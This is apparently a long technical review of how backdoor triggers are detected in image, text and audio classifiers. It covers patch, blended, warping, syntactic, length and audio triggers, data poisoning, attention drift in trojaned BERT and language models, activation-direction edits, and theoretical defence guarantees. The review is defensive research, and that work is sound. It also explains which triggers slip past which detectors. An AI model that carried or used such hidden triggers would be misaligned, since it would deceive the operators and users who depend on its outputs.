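# Detecting inputs that trigger a hidden misclassification in image, text and audio classifiers

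## What a triggered misclassification is, and what a detector must decide

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels. It may sort photographs of road signs by type, film reviews by mood, or voice recordings by speaker. Modern classifiers are usually neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical units (neurons) joined by adjustable connections (weights). Training changes the weights until the network labels a large set of examples correctly. A network can have millions of weights, and nobody can tell from looking at them how it will treat every possible input. People who buy or download a classifier therefore test it by running it on examples that were not in its training data and counting the correct labels.

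That check does not detect a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into the network. The behaviour stays inactive until an input contains a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. The network then gives the input a label that the attacker chose beforehand, called the target class. On clean inputs, which have no trigger, the network performs about as well as one without a backdoor, so ordinary testing shows nothing wrong.

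### A stop sign with a yellow sticker

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and pays someone else to do it. The user specifies the design, gets the weights back, and accepts them if the network is accurate enough on a private set of test images. Gu and colleagues acted as a dishonest trainer. They trained a network to find road signs in photographs taken from a car and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs, and the training data included mislabelled stop signs with a small yellow square on them.

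A network trained without the backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy over the three classes. The backdoored network averaged 89.3% on clean images, close enough to pass an accuracy check, but it labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Triggers shaped like a bomb and a flower worked slightly more often, at 94.2% and 93.7%. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

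Average accuracy does not show the differences between classes. When the trigger was a yellow square, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. A user who checked each class might have noticed the drop, but would have had no reason to connect it with stickers.

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is a small change to an input that makes an honestly trained network misclassify it. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a model that nobody tampered with. In a backdoor attack, the attacker has tampered with the model and can choose a trigger that is easy to produce, robust and easy to overlook.

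### The detection task in symbols

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, state the task in a form that fits nearly all the work on it. Write M(x) for the label that the network M gives to an input x, and y for the correct label. T is the trigger function: it takes an input and returns the same input with the trigger in it. The target class is t. Two probabilities then describe a backdoored network:

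clean accuracy = P[ M(x) = y ]

attack success rate = P[ M(T(x)) = t ], over inputs whose correct label y is not t

The restriction in the second line matters because "speed limit" is the right answer for a speed-limit sign, with or without a sticker, so counting such signs would inflate the attack success rate. Xie and colleagues assume an attacker who wants clean accuracy close to that of a network without a backdoor and a high attack success rate, for example above 80%.

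A detector D receives one input at a time and returns 1 (reject) or 0 (accept). It should satisfy two conditions:

D(T(x)) = 1 whenever M(T(x)) = t

D(x) = 0 for every clean x

The first condition covers only triggered inputs on which the trigger works. If a stop sign carries the yellow square and the network still labels it a stop sign, the detector may let it through, since the trigger has done no harm. The second condition covers all clean inputs, including those that the network gets wrong for ordinary reasons. For example, this kind of detector should not report a blurred stop sign that the network mistakes for a warning sign.

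Detecting triggered inputs is only one kind of defence. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, sort defences by when they act: before training, during it, after it, or when an input arrives. Before training, a defender can remove poisoned examples from the training data, but this does not help someone who receives a finished network without its data. After training, a defender can examine the whole network. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a security firm with full access to the weights and about 1,000 unlabelled images. For each class, the firm searches for a small change that pushes those images into the class, and if one class stands out from the rest, it declares the network backdoored. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examines a small language model without running it, computing from its weights which word fragment most probably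 belongs to the trigger. Both methods assess the network and do not determine whether a particular input contains a trigger. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), filtering inputs is most attractive where the operator can neither retrain the network nor inspect it.

### Probing a part and watching the response

To recognise a trigger without knowing what it looks like, detectors usually interfere with some component and compare the network's response with its response to ordinary inputs. "Component-level probing" is a convenient description of this approach, but not an established name. Researchers use more specific terms, such as perturbation-based detection or activation analysis.

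The component may be a part of the input. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy divide an image into regions, replace one region at a time with plausible filler, and query the classifier again. If the label changes, the region is suspect. Painting over the sticker on the stop sign, for example, should change the label from "speed limit" back to "stop". But painting over the word STOP on a clean sign may change the label too. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reduce such false alarms by excluding large regions from the test, because these probably show the main object or the background. This assumes that the trigger is not in a large region, and the test cannot detect one that is.

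The component may instead be a part of the network. Gu and colleagues averaged the activations (the numbers that neurons output) in the last convolutional layer of a road-sign network, and found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. Watching those neurons would be an excellent way to detect the trigger, but they were found by comparing triggered images with clean ones, and a defender normally has no triggered images. A defender can record activations on clean inputs and treat large departures from them as suspicious.

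It is also possible to change the network and see what is left. Xie and colleagues take a copy of the suspect network and train it briefly on clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The copy soon loses its ability to classify ordinary images, but the backdoor remains. An input on which the damaged copy still agrees with the original network is therefore probably a triggered one. (Strictly speaking this alters all the weights and not one part of them, so it sits at the edge of the description.)

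Whatever the defender changes, two patterns of response can reveal a trigger. One is over-robustness, where the prediction stays the same despite changes that should alter it. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to classify handwritten digits, with a small square in the corner as the trigger and 7 as the target class. They then blended an image of an 8 with images of other digits. Without the square, the predicted digit varied from blend to blend, as expected for a mixed image. With the square, the network predicted 7 every time, because the label depended only on the square, which remained intact after blending.

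The other pattern is fragility, where the prediction changes under alterations that should not matter. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speech trigger that consists of the echo of a particular room. A small change in the acoustics stops the trigger from working, and the label returns to the correct one. A clean recording of the same sentence would usually keep its label, since a good speech classifier tolerates some echo and noise. The stop sign is also a case of fragility, because its predicted label changes when Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method paints over the sticker and leaves the rest of the sign untouched.

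Whether a change of label is suspicious therefore depends on how the input was changed. An input is suspicious if its label stays the same after a destructive change, such as mixing in another speaker, or if its label changes after a harmless one, such as adding mild noise. Wang and colleagues argue that a detector that looks for only one of these patterns will miss triggers that show only the other, and they measure both. The argument is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out a trigger that shows neither.

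### What the defender has to work with

Detection methods differ in how much access to the classifier they need. The most restrictive case is black-box access with labels only, which Wang and colleagues describe as standard for commercial prediction services. Each probe then shows only whether the label changed, so the defender has to compute a score from many probes. Some services also return confidences, the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, which let the defender measure shifts in a prediction even when the label stays the same. With white-box access, the defender also has the weights and activations.

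Many methods also need a trusted set, a small collection of inputs that the defender knows to be clean. It does not need to contain examples of the attack, and in practice it cannot, because an attacker would not supply them.

| Detector | Access to the network | Trusted inputs | What the defender measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Labels | None | Whether the label changes when filler replaces one image region |
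| Wang and colleagues | Labels | Clean recordings | How often the label changes under mixing and under mild distortion |
| Gao and colleagues | Confidences | A small set of clean images | How unsure the network is after blending |
| Xie and colleagues | Weights | 2,000 clean images in the main tests | Whether retrained copies support the original label |

Many researchers put a "grey-box" category between black-box and white-box, but they use the term inconsistently. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use it to mean partial access, which can be access to some of the weights, some validation data, or a substitute network. Wang and colleagues use it for methods that need the network's internals but not its training data, and they put Xie and colleagues' detector in this category. It is safer to check what a method requires than to rely on its category name.

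### Scores, thresholds and how to measure success

Most detectors compute a suspicion score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The detection rate is the share of triggered inputs that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that do. Gao and colleagues use terms from identity checks, calling a false positive a "false rejection" and a missed trigger a "false acceptance", so their false acceptance rate equals one minus the detection rate.

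A defender without triggered examples cannot choose the threshold by its detection rate. The false positive rate, on the other hand, can be estimated from trusted inputs alone, and Gao and colleagues show how. They blend the incoming image with N others, obtain the class probabilities for each blend, and compute the average entropy:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ

Here pₙᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to class i for the n-th blend. The entropy H is zero if the network assigns all the probability to one class for every blend, and it grows as the probability spreads across classes, so a low value is suspicious. For clean handwritten digits and N = 100, H had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. Gao and colleagues treat these values as normally distributed and set the threshold at the value below which 1% of clean inputs should fall, here 0.026. Any input with a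 lower entropy raises an alarm. The defender chooses the 1%, and the detection rate follows from that choice.

For the square trigger, lowering the false positive rate made the detector miss more triggered digits: 0.75% at a false positive rate of 3%, 1.1% at 2%, and 1.85% at 1%. Gao and colleagues write that a setting of 1% always kept the misses below 1%, but their own figures for this trigger contradict this. When they asked for a false positive rate of 0.05%, the calculated threshold was below zero. Entropy is never negative, so a detector with that threshold would never raise an alarm. A normal curve may describe typical clean inputs well but rare, extreme ones poorly.

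A false alarm does harm even if nobody looks at it, because the system has refused to classify a clean input. Xie and colleagues therefore count a clean input as correct only if the network labels it correctly and the detector accepts it. They count an attack as successful only if the network outputs the target class and the detector accepts the input. By these measures, in a comparison on small colour photographs, Gao and colleagues' detector lowered average attack success from 97.2% to 48.7% and average clean accuracy from 93.2% to 83.9%.

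Because every threshold gives a different pair of rates, researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5 (100% and 50% in many papers).

AUROC can also fall far below 50%. Wang and colleagues tested TeCo, a detector from image research that examines how robust predictions are to common corruptions, on a speaker-recognition network. Against the room-echo trigger its AUROC was 4.77%, meaning it almost always ranked clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. Reversing the score would give about 95%. But the same detector reached 85.36% against an ultrasonic trigger without reversal, so a defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether to reverse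 the score.

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of triggered inputs missed equals the share of clean inputs flagged. Wang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 97.92% and an average EER of 4.54% for their own detector. At that EER, the detector misses about one in 22 triggered recordings and wrongly flags about one in 22 clean ones. Finding the threshold requires triggered examples, so the EER is useful for comparing methods in the laboratory, but a defender can't select it as a setting.

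### Why most alarms may be false

An error rate of about 5% on both clean and triggered inputs may or may not be tolerable, depending on how often triggers occur. Neither the AUROC nor the EER accounts for that frequency.

Suppose that a classifier receives 100,000 inputs, of which 10 are triggered, and that the detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 9.5 of the 10 triggered inputs on average. It also raises an alarm for 5% of the 99,990 clean ones, which makes about 5,000 false alarms. Out of some 5,009 alarms, then, 9.5 are real, or 0.19%. In general, if p is the share of inputs that are triggered, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

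share of alarms that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a small installation that writes a million log entries a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, the false alarm rate would have to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that the person on duty would learn to ignore them. His traffic figures were assumptions, as are the 10 triggered inputs above, but wherever attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false.

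The false positive rate therefore deserves most of the attention. In the example with 100,000 inputs, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% increases the share of alarms that are real from 0.19% to 0.20%, while cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% increases it to 1.9%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only one false alarm per 10,500 or so clean inputs.

How much the 5,000 false alarms matter depends on what the system does after an alarm. If it asks a driver to take over, that many would make it unusable, but if it runs a slower second check, they may be acceptable. An input that raises no alarm is very probably clean, because on average only 0.5 of the roughly 95,000 such inputs contain a trigger.

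Published tests rarely resemble this situation. Gao and colleagues used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger. At that ratio, a detector that catches 95% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would be right in 95% of its alarms. For most triggers they observed no errors of either kind. But even with no false alarms on 2,000 clean images, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 0.15%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 100,000 inputs containing 10 triggered ones would produce about 150 false alarms.

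## Kinds of trigger and how they act inside a classifier

A detector that catches one kind of trigger can miss another. For example, covering one small part of the input at a time works better for detecting a sticker, which occupies one spot in an image, than for detecting a room echo, which alters an entire recording. Triggers also differ in which inputs they affect and in how they show up in a network's activations.

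### What triggers look and sound like

The yellow square on the stop sign is a patch trigger, which replaces a small area of the image with fixed pixels. A blended trigger mixes a whole picture, such as a Hello Kitty drawing, into the input. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FREEEAGLE*, write this as

triggered image = α · pattern + (1 − α) · original image

With a small α, the pattern is only faintly visible. Patches and blended patterns are the same for every image. A warping trigger bends the image slightly, so the pixels that change depend on what the image shows. An input-specific trigger uses a different pattern for each image, so a defender has no single pattern to search for. Fu and colleagues also describe triggers that consist of ordinary content. For example, a backdoored classifier might recognise sheep correctly but label a sheep in a green meadow as a wolf.

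The simplest text trigger is an inserted word or sentence. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that labels a favourable film review negative when "Entirely" is added at the front. A syntactic trigger is a sentence structure, such as an opening subordinate clause, and a style trigger is a manner of writing, such as biblical prose. Neither depends on a particular word. Length can also be a trigger. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor in a language model that responds to inputs of at least 90 tokens (words or fragments of words).

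An audio trigger can be a sine tone, which is a pure, steady pitch, or a background sound such as birdsong. An ultrasonic trigger is too high for people to hear, but some microphones record it. Other audio triggers change the whole recording. Wang and colleagues use room echo, and a trigger can also be a shift in the speaker's pitch or a change of emotion that makes a calm voice sound angry.

### Which inputs a trigger affects

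The most common backdoor in research makes the classifier assign triggered inputs from any class to one target class. A source-specific backdoor works only on certain classes, so a sticker might make the classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs but have no effect on warning signs. Fu and colleagues explain that an attacker might want this restriction because other people cannot use a face-recognition backdoor that works only on the attacker's own face, even if they discover the trigger.

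An all-to-all backdoor makes the model label each class as a different one, such as 3 as 4 and 4 as 5 in a digit classifier. An untargeted backdoor causes wrong labels without favouring any particular one. Detectors that look for a single target class have trouble with both. A model that takes an image and a question together can also have a two-part trigger, made up of a mark in the image and a key word in the question. If only one is present, the model answers normally.

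### How triggers get into a network

Attackers usually insert a backdoor by poisoning the training data. In a dirty-label attack they add the trigger to some examples and change their labels, and in a clean-label attack they leave the labels correct. They can also tamper with the training code, edit the weights of a finished network, or alter the architecture so that it contains a part that responds to the trigger. Retraining the weights may not remove an architectural backdoor.

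A trigger can also arise without an attacker. If most training photographs of sheep show grass, a network may learn to treat grass as evidence of sheep and label a dog on a lawn as a sheep. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, note that backdoor triggers can be seen as a special case of such superficial correlations. A detector may respond to both alike, so an alarm does not prove that anyone tampered with the network.

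### What makes an image trigger work

Researchers had tested image triggers with so many different settings that their results were hard to compare. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) therefore varied the settings systematically in *SoK*. They placed a square patch in five positions, in three colours and at three sizes (4%, 6% and 8% of the image's width and height), and they poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training images. They used four standard networks and three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in 10 classes) and TinyImageNet (colour photographs in 200 classes). In total they trained about 11,000 backdoored networks, starting from existing networks and retraining mainly the final layers.

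The trigger's size mattered more than the poisoning rate. In one network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, enlarging the square trigger from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the attack success rate from 40% to over 90%. The larger square still covers only 0.64% of the image's area.

No position or colour worked best on every dataset. Black squares in the corners did poorly on MNIST, where the background is already black. On TinyImageNet, squares worked in the middle but mostly failed in the corners, while on the other two datasets small squares did worse in the middle. The network also mattered. AlexNet, the oldest of the four, resisted most patches, and Abad and colleagues could not fully explain why.

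Abad and colleagues also tested two triggers that cover the whole image. WaNet warps the image, and SSBA hides a pattern in it that is specific to that image. With 2% of the images poisoned, the patch reached an attack success rate of 99%, SSBA at most 90% and WaNet at most 59%. With 0.5% poisoned, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. They concluded that whole-image triggers may be impractical for an attacker who controls little of the data.

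Later work suggests that the conclusion holds only for low poisoning rates. In *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026), WaNet reached 95.8% on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. With 1% poisoned, some of the networks that Karayalçin and colleagues examined reached only 40–70%. Faint triggers can evidently work very well, but they seem to need more poisoned data than a patch does.

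Abad and colleagues also drew heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each label. In three of the four networks, the hottest region moved to the square when it was present. A heat map can show that a trigger and a response occur together, but researchers have to change a component to find out whether it causes the wrong label.

### A trigger direction in vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues made such changes in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. A series of layers then updates the tokens. An additional class token gathers information from the patches, and the network computes the label from it.

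For a set of n images, Karayalçin and colleagues compared the activations with and without the trigger at a given layer:

r = (1/n) Σ [ h(T(x)) − h(x) ]

Here h(x) is the vector of activations that image x produces at that layer, and T(x) is the same image with the trigger. The average difference r is a direction in activation space. If r represents the trigger, adding it to a clean image's activations should switch the backdoor on, and subtracting it from a triggered image's activations should switch it off.

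They tested this on 33 networks in which the trigger worked at least 90% of the time. Adding r to all the tokens of clean images made the networks assign 93.7% of the images to the target class. Subtracting r from triggered images raised the share classified correctly from 2.1% to 53.8%. Changing only the class token had weaker effects.

A more demanding test was to remove the direction from the weights. For r scaled to length 1, each weight matrix W that writes into the tokens becomes

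W_new = W − r rᵀ W

After this change, those parts of the network can no longer add anything along r. Average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean inputs fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The backdoor survived only with a blended pattern on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

On the datasets with 100 or 200 classes, the small loss of clean accuracy does not show that the edit left the target class usable. An edit that stopped the network from ever choosing that class would also have made attack success collapse, and it would have lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is about what the networks lost. On CIFAR-10, losing one of the ten classes would have lowered accuracy by nearly ten points, but the actual loss was 1.5, so there, at least, the edit removed the backdoor and left the target class usable.

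The direction reaches the class token in earlier layers for warping and other faint triggers spread over the whole image than for patch triggers and blended patterns. Karayalçin and colleagues say this is because each image patch contains enough of a faint trigger to be recognisable by itself, whereas a fixed picture looks different in each patch. All of these experiments relied on knowing the trigger, so they explain how backdoors work but are not a practical defence.

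### FIRE: correcting the label by subtraction

Ahlers and colleagues found similar directions in convolutional networks, an older design for images. Their method, FIRE, uses these directions to correct predictions, not to detect which inputs contain a trigger. They first measured how well subtraction can work when the trigger is known. For each backdoor, they averaged the difference in activations over 100 pairs of clean and triggered images, subtracted that average at one of five depths, and let the remaining layers compute the label. The table gives the percentage of triggered images that received the correct label in one CIFAR-10 network design, with depth 0 nearest the input.

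| Trigger | No correction | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5.3 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 |
| Blended pattern | 0.2 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 3.9 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| Input-specific (InputAware) | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 |

Clean accuracy was between 91% and 94%, so subtraction at the best depth recovered nearly all of the accuracy. A patch changes the early activations in much the same way in every image, so subtraction works in the early layers. Warping moves different pixels in each image, and a common shift in the activations appears only after further processing. For the input-specific trigger, the common shift appears only at the last depth. The vision transformers behaved similarly. Adding the direction to all tokens worked from the first layers for a patch,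 but only starting a few layers in for WaNet, a warping trigger.

Subtraction at the best depth brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of 21 combinations of network, image collection and trigger. Ahlers and colleagues write "over half", but their results do not support this. The largest gap was 13.4 points, for the input-specific trigger on traffic signs.

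In normal use, FIRE has no access to the trigger. It relies on another detector to flag inputs and compares their average activations with those of 100 clean images. It also compares each flagged image with a blurred and recoloured copy, on the assumption that these changes damage the trigger more than the object. FIRE combines the two estimates, updates them with every flagged input, and tries the subtraction at each depth in turn until the label changes. Average accuracy on triggered images rose from 21.8% for the first flagged input to 72.8% for the tenth, across seven backdoors in the same CIFAR-10 network design, including the four in the table.

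Those figures apply when every flagged input has a trigger. When 20% of flagged inputs were clean, accuracy at the tenth input fell by only 4.3 points on average. But assuming that 80% of alarms are right is optimistic if triggers are rare. In the earlier example with 10 triggered inputs in 100,000, only 0.19% of alarms were real. FIRE would then estimate its direction almost entirely from clean images, and because it outputs the first changed label it finds, it could turn correct labels into wrong ones.

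### Attention drift in text classifiers

Lyu and colleagues looked for the trigger in a different component, the attention heads of BERT, a widely used text network. When BERT updates its representation of a word, each head uses attention weights, which add up to 1, to set how much information to take from every other word. Lyu and colleagues say a head has a focus if more than a set fraction of the words in a sentence give their largest weight to the same word.

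In the film review, one head focused on "Brilliant" until "Entirely" appeared, and then most words gave their largest weight to "Entirely". Lyu and colleagues call this attention drift. They grouped heads by their focus before the trigger appeared: a strongly positive or negative word, a separator such as a full stop, or some other word. Among networks trained on IMDB film reviews, 86% of the backdoored ones had drift in at least one separator head, compared with 1% of the clean ones. For heads focused on strongly positive or negative words, the figures were 79% and 10%. *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) reports that about 94% of 95 backdoored networks had heads fixed on the trigger, while none of 94 clean networks did.

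In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) removed the drifting heads to test whether drift causes the wrong label. Accuracy on triggered reviews rose by 22 to 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset. On IMDB, removing only the separator heads raised accuracy by 22 points, while removing only the heads focused on emotional words raised it by 2. Lyu had expected the emotional words to matter more, and suggests that the separator heads have a larger effect because there are more of them.

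Drifting heads therefore carry part of the trigger's effect, but probably not all of it. The backdoors usually worked more than 95% of the time, so a gain of 32 points still leaves most triggered reviews with the wrong label. Removing heads is also an imprecise test, because up to 26 of the network's 96 heads showed drift on IMDB, and removing that many may disturb processing unrelated to the trigger.

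Recent studies of large language models use finer interventions, although these models generate text and most of the backdoors affect which language they write in. *LLM Forensics* (2026) splits the activations into many separate features, rebuilds them without the suspected features, and measures how often the trigger still works. The test counts only if the trigger works at least half the time when the activations are rebuilt with all the features, because otherwise the rebuilding itself could have disabled the backdoor. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) locates triggers that switch the output language in the early layers, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. Many of the attention heads involved also handle ordinary language, so removing them would be risky.

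For the length trigger, *MetaBackdoor* changed the position numbers that the model assigns to tokens. Raising all the numbers by the same amount made no difference, but spacing them further apart often set off the backdoor in texts that were too short to trigger it. The backdoor therefore responds to the distance between tokens rather than to any individual word. Attention drift would be unlikely to reveal such a trigger, and perhaps syntax and style triggers too, since none of them gives the attention heads a particular word to focus on.

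### Which triggers should survive a change, and which should break

The success of adding and subtracting directions suggests a simple way to predict how a triggered input will respond to probing. Suppose that the object in an image gives the correct class a lead of m over the target class, and that the trigger adds τ to the target class's score. The network then chooses the target class when

τ > m

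A change that destroys the object reduces m. If it leaves τ alone, the target class leads by more than before, and the prediction is over-robust. The prediction is fragile when a change damages the trigger but not the object, because τ falls and the correct label returns once τ is smaller than m. Real networks do not simply add two numbers, but the approximation is useful.

A patch, an inserted word and a sine tone should therefore be over-robust when a detector alters the rest of the input, and fragile when it removes the trigger. Warping and faint input-specific patterns should be fragile under mild changes such as blurring. Input-specific patterns should also fail when the image is blended with another, because each pattern fits only its own image. The table applies the same reasoning to the other forms, and most of its entries are predictions rather than test results.

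| Trigger | Should survive | Should break under |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, inserted word or sentence, sine tone, environmental sound | Changes to the rest of the input | Covering or deleting the trigger |
| Blended pattern | Covering any one region | Replacing most of the image |
| Warping | Covering any one region | Resizing or blurring |
| Input-specific pattern | Few changes | Blurring, or blending with another image |
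| Syntax or style | Replacing single words | Rephrasing the whole text |
| Ultrasound | Mixing in audible speech | Filtering out high frequencies |
| Room echo | Few changes | Slightly different acoustics |
| Pitch or emotion change | Mild noise | Reversing the change, or mixing in another voice |

Ahlers and colleagues shrank triggered images of traffic signs and filled in the border. The correct label returned for 92% of images with a faint trigger hidden in the image's frequencies, 42% with warping, 27% with a patch, and only 4% with a blended pattern. As predicted, the faint trigger was the most fragile. But the same treatment restored the label for 67% of patched images in a CIFAR-10 network, so the trigger's form alone does not determine how fragile it is.

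How a trigger behaves also depends on the condition under which it works, not only on its form. If it sends inputs of every class to one target, destroying the object in the input doesn't disable it. A source-specific trigger needs the features of its source class, so a change that destroys the object can also disable the trigger. Fu and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues' blending test, which looks for over-robustness, works less well on source-specific backdoors. An all-to-all backdoor should also escape the test, because its wrong label depends on the object and so varies from blend to blend, as a clean prediction does. An untargeted backdoor may have no stable label to detect. A two-part trigger should fail when either the mark or the key word is missing, but survive most changes to the rest of the input.

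Ahlers and colleagues point out that a trigger may keep working after an image is resized, blurred or otherwise varied if the backdoored network was trained on images changed in the same ways. A defender who expects a faint trigger to be fragile could then see that the label hasn't changed and mistake the input for a clean one.

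## What theory says about detecting a triggered input

A defender who does not know the trigger cannot be sure whether to look for over-robustness or fragility. A detector with a proven success rate against every possible trigger would solve this problem. Theorists have proved some such guarantees, but only under assumptions about how the attacker chooses the trigger, how complex the classifier can be and how much computing time the defender has.

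### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe detection as a game. The classifiers in it are functions that give each input the label 0 or 1. Both players must work within a fixed class of functions, F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game has four moves:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from F and a distribution D, which sets how likely each input is.
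2. The trigger x* is a random draw from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give x* a different label from f, and it may differ from f on at most a share ε of the inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with the trigger x*. The defender must say which.

The defender can read the full description of the function it receives, draw more inputs from D, and see how the function labels them. The defender never sees both f and f*, so it cannot compare them. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. F is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some method gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, where guessing would be right with probability 1/2.

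The second move matters because, without a random trigger, the attacker can make the two cases look the same. Suppose that inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and that each function in F labels exactly one input 1 and all the others 0. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, they could choose the f that labels only x* with 1, and an f* that labels only some other random input with 1. This would in effect remove an existing backdoor instead of inserting one. The two functions differ on only two inputs out of 2ⁿ. In both cases, the defender almost always receives a function that labels one random input 1, together with a random input that it labels 0, and can only guess which case it is.

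This trick fails when the attacker has to choose f first. In that case, f almost certainly labels the random trigger 0, so f* must label it 1, and the defender can raise an alarm whenever the label is 1.

### VC dimension and a majority vote

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible F is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that F shatters. F shatters a set if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to its inputs, some function in F produces those labels. In the example above, the VC dimension is 1, because F can give any single input either label but cannot label two inputs 1 at once.

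Christiano and colleagues prove that with unlimited computing time, the best confidence a defender can achieve is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ( VC(F) · ε ) )

The symbol Θ means that the formula is exact only up to a constant factor. Their proof also gives constants. Writing d for the VC dimension, one method wins with a probability of at least 1 − 15dε, and no method can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, except that guessing always gives 1/2. For d = 100, the limits are:

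| ε | d · ε | The defender can guarantee at least | No defender can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 50% | 50.5% |

At ε = 0.01 there is no meaningful guarantee, and no method does noticeably better than random guessing against the worst-case attacker. Backdoors that affect fewer inputs are easier to detect because a small ε restricts the attacker, who must find a function in F that behaves normally on almost all inputs but not on x*. If F is not very flexible, such functions are rare.

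The defender tries to predict which label the original function would have given the suspect input. They draw a sample of random inputs, label them with the received function, and apply a learning rule that predicts the suspect input's label from these examples alone. If the prediction differs from the label the received function gives, it counts as a vote for an alarm. The defender repeats this with new samples and follows the majority.

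The sample must be large enough for the learning rule to learn from, but if the defender has received f*, a large sample will probably include some inputs on which f* differs from f, and these can cause the rule to err. The proof uses about 1/(5ε) examples. For d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, that is 20,000 examples, with at most a 20% chance of including one of these inputs, and the learning rule itself errs on at most 0.5% of random inputs. Voting over independent samples removes the effect of the 20% chance, but it may not remove the 0.5% error, since the rule could fail on the same input every time. The proof therefore allows for 1% false alarms and 2% missed triggers, which gives the 98.5% in the table. At ε = 0.01, the sample shrinks to 20 examples, too few to learn a class with a VC dimension of 100.

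Xie and colleagues' detector instead retrains a copy of the classifier so that it keeps the backdoor and loses the ordinary behaviour. Christiano and colleagues also describe a method that does not require relearning. The defender draws one function at random from F, with functions closer to the received one more likely to be drawn, and checks whether the drawn and received functions give the suspect input the same label. The guarantee is only slightly weaker, and they hope that approximations of this method will need less computation.

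### What changes when computing time is limited

The running time of the learning rule in the proof grows exponentially with the input length. A detector is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the input length and 1/δ, provided ε is small enough.

Some classes of functions have efficient learning algorithms, and for these classes detection is also efficient. Under the standard definition, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, such an algorithm uses random labelled examples to find, with high probability, a function that is right on nearly all inputs. A defender can use this algorithm in place of the slow rule and vote as before.

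The converse is false, because some classes that no efficient algorithm can learn can still be defended. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of 2ⁿ random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn this class, but the attacker cannot find an f* that nearly agrees with f, so the defender wins by never raising an alarm. They then extend the class so that each function lists one exceptional input in its description. This makes attacks possible, but the defender only has to check whether the suspect input is the listed exception. The proof assumes that every program can consult a shared random function. The same result for ordinary, efficiently computable functions is an open conjecture.

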